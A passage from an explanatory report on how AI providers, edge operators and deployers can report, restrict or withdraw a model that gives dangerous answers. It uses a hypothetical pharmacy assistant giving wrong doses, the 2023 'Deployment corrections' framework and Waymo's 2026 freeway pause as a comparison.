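| AI Act, systemic-risk models | The model's provider | Without undue delay | Only if the supplier's model qualifies |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
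| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No, and not in force until January |
| EU NIS2 | Network, cloud and data-centre companies | 24 hours | Arguably |
| US FCC outage rules | Communications carriers | Often two hours | No, because calls still connect |

Reporting deadlines are also much too long to use for corrections. At 120 dangerous answers a day, the model would give 360 in 72 hours and 1,800 in 15 days. The three companies have to set their own correction deadline in their contracts.

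### When the law limits logging

A full content log would help the pharmacy find everyone who received a wrong dose, but privacy law limits what the companies may keep.

The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection and communications privacy laws in place, as Osborne Clarke's text confirms. The ePrivacy directive generally forbids anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications without the users' consent, except for storage that is technically necessary to deliver them. This applies to an operator carrying a question across its network. When the operator's server also answers the question for the pharmacy, the operator may be acting as the pharmacy's contractor under data protection law. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about where one role ends and the other begins. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping its network systems separate from the system that answers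 questions, so that network staff can't read the pharmacy's log.

Voice services in the United States must also comply with laws on recording calls. Federal wiretap law generally requires only one party's consent to record a call, but California requires everyone's consent if the call is confidential. An AI receptionist that records calls from California should announce this at the start of each call.

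European data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and gives health data extra protection. But the AI Act's six-month rule covers records of events, which need not include the full text of conversations. An operator could keep the time, site, release and filter score for six months. It could keep the text for 30 days, or longer if the text is connected to a complaint, so the pharmacy would still have Monday's conversations on Thursday.

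### The 2023 proposal for deployment corrections

In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out a four-stage process that a developer should follow to restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They based it on standard cybersecurity practice and wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, with catastrophes such as engineered pandemics in mind.

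In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who may act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers whose users could be hurt by an interruption. Monitoring, the second stage, draws on tests of the deployed model, checks of inputs and outputs, users' reports and the news. In the execution stage, the developer contains the harm, informs authorities and customers, switches critical customers to their fallbacks and works on the cause. In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repair, preferably with outsiders, before restoring service, and reviews why earlier checks missed the problem.

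In one of their hypothetical cases, a model starts giving irrelevant answers at night. When more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, software automatically cuts off all but a few essential users. The security team's leader later shuts down the rest without waiting for the sleeping chief executive, because the written plan allows it. The pharmacy's model would never reach a 3% limit, because only 0.02% of its answers are dangerous. The pharmacy needs a different trigger, such as a single credible report of a dangerous dose.

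O'Brien and colleagues group the possible corrections into five types, which would affect the pharmacy's service differently:

- **Restricting users.** Blocking accounts works against fraudsters, but here the users have done nothing wrong. Limiting access to pharmacists, who should recognise a bad dose, would help.
- **Limiting frequency.** Halving the number of questions would leave about 60 dangerous answers a day.
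- **Restricting capabilities or features.** A filter could block any dose above the published maximum.
- **Restricting uses.** The app could refer all questions about doses to a pharmacist. If a classifier recognised 95% of them, about six dangerous answers a day would remain, while most of the other 480,000 questions could continue.
- **Shutting down.** This stops every dangerous answer and every useful one.

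On Thursday the companies have received one complaint and don't yet know that Monday's release caused the problem. Restricting questions about doses is a good first step, because it removes most of the danger while engineers compare the two releases. The engineers can then roll back and test the old release before lifting the restriction.

The authority to act matters as much as the list. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any production-line worker can pull to stop the line. An edge contract could similarly let the duty staff of any of the three companies suspend answers about doses for a few hours. It should also exempt such suspensions from uptime guarantees, so that nobody has to risk a penalty payment to protect a patient.

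The proposal has weaknesses, which O'Brien and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less careful rival. Withdrawal also gets harder as more businesses depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many had come to rely on either.

Later frameworks add detail to this plan. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats that corrections depend on preset thresholds and continuous logging. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST replaced the cybersecurity guide behind the four stages with one that treats incident response as part of everyday risk management. The *AI Incident Response Framework*, published the same year by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, concentrates on attacks such as prompt injection, in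 which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. This focus is useful for a security team, but no attacker caused the wrong doses, and a team that looks only for attackers may close the case too early.

### Who can make each correction

O'Brien and colleagues mainly advise developers to keep control of access to their models. If a partner company holds the weights, its contract should oblige it to make the developer's corrections. On an edge network, the weights may be at hundreds of sites the developer doesn't own, so this clause could be its only control over them.

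| Correction | Operator runs everything | Operator hosts another company's model | Tenant runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Operator | Whoever holds the accounts; the operator can block a whole tenant | Tenant |
| Limit frequency | Operator | Operator, for each tenant | Tenant; the operator can reduce its bandwidth or machines |
| Restrict features | Operator | Supplier changes the model; the operator can add a filter if the contract allows | Tenant |
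| Restrict uses | Operator | Tenant changes its app; the others can require it by contract | Tenant; the operator can forbid a use but hardly check |
| Shut down | Operator | Operator; the supplier by contract | Tenant; the operator, by cutting it off |

The pharmacy's service belongs in the middle column, where the most useful correction is to restrict what the service is used for, which the tenant mainly controls. The operator can act fastest but has only crude tools. It would be sensible to build the restriction into the app before launch, with a switch that the operator and supplier can also use.

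O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their main proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". In an appendix, they give companies that rent out computing a supporting role: knowing who their large customers are, maintaining a point of contact for law enforcement, helping to trace an incident and shutting the model down. They compare this to closing the servers behind an illegal website. Edge operators could do all of this, though a customer they disconnected would still have the model's weights.

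### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, restricted freeway driving across a whole fleet in November 2026. Its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones on California freeways, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from all California freeways. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that they could still use surface streets.

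The order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Five of its 13 areas had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was sensible, since a weakness in handling roadworks would probably affect the cars in other states too. An AI operator that receives an order from one country should likewise check every site with the same release. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was Waymo's second freeway halt in California that year, which suggests that whatever Waymo changed after the first was not enough.

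Restricting use let Waymo remove a danger before it had a repair. By November 30 the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. People learn about a defect from a recall, but the car is no safer without a fix. The city service, which Fortune put at more than half a million rides a week in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, kept running. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted from the freeway incidents, so the regulator had acted on near misses. An AI operator could likewise restrict a model after it gives a dangerous answer, even if nobody followed it.

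The comparison makes restricting an AI system look easier than it is, for two reasons. Waymo controls both its cars and the software that drives them, so it could impose the restriction without another company's consent. It can also tell from a map whether a road is a freeway, whereas the pharmacy's app has to recognise a question about doses from the customer's wording. Its classifier may miss a customer who asks whether "two more before bed" would be all right.

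Waymo also needs evidence before it can return to the freeways. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company is still testing with trained specialists. The pharmacy could similarly have its pharmacists check answers about doses drafted by the repaired model. At the old error rate, 3,000 drafts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one dangerous dose. If the pharmacists found none in that many, it would be reasonable evidence that the repair had helped.
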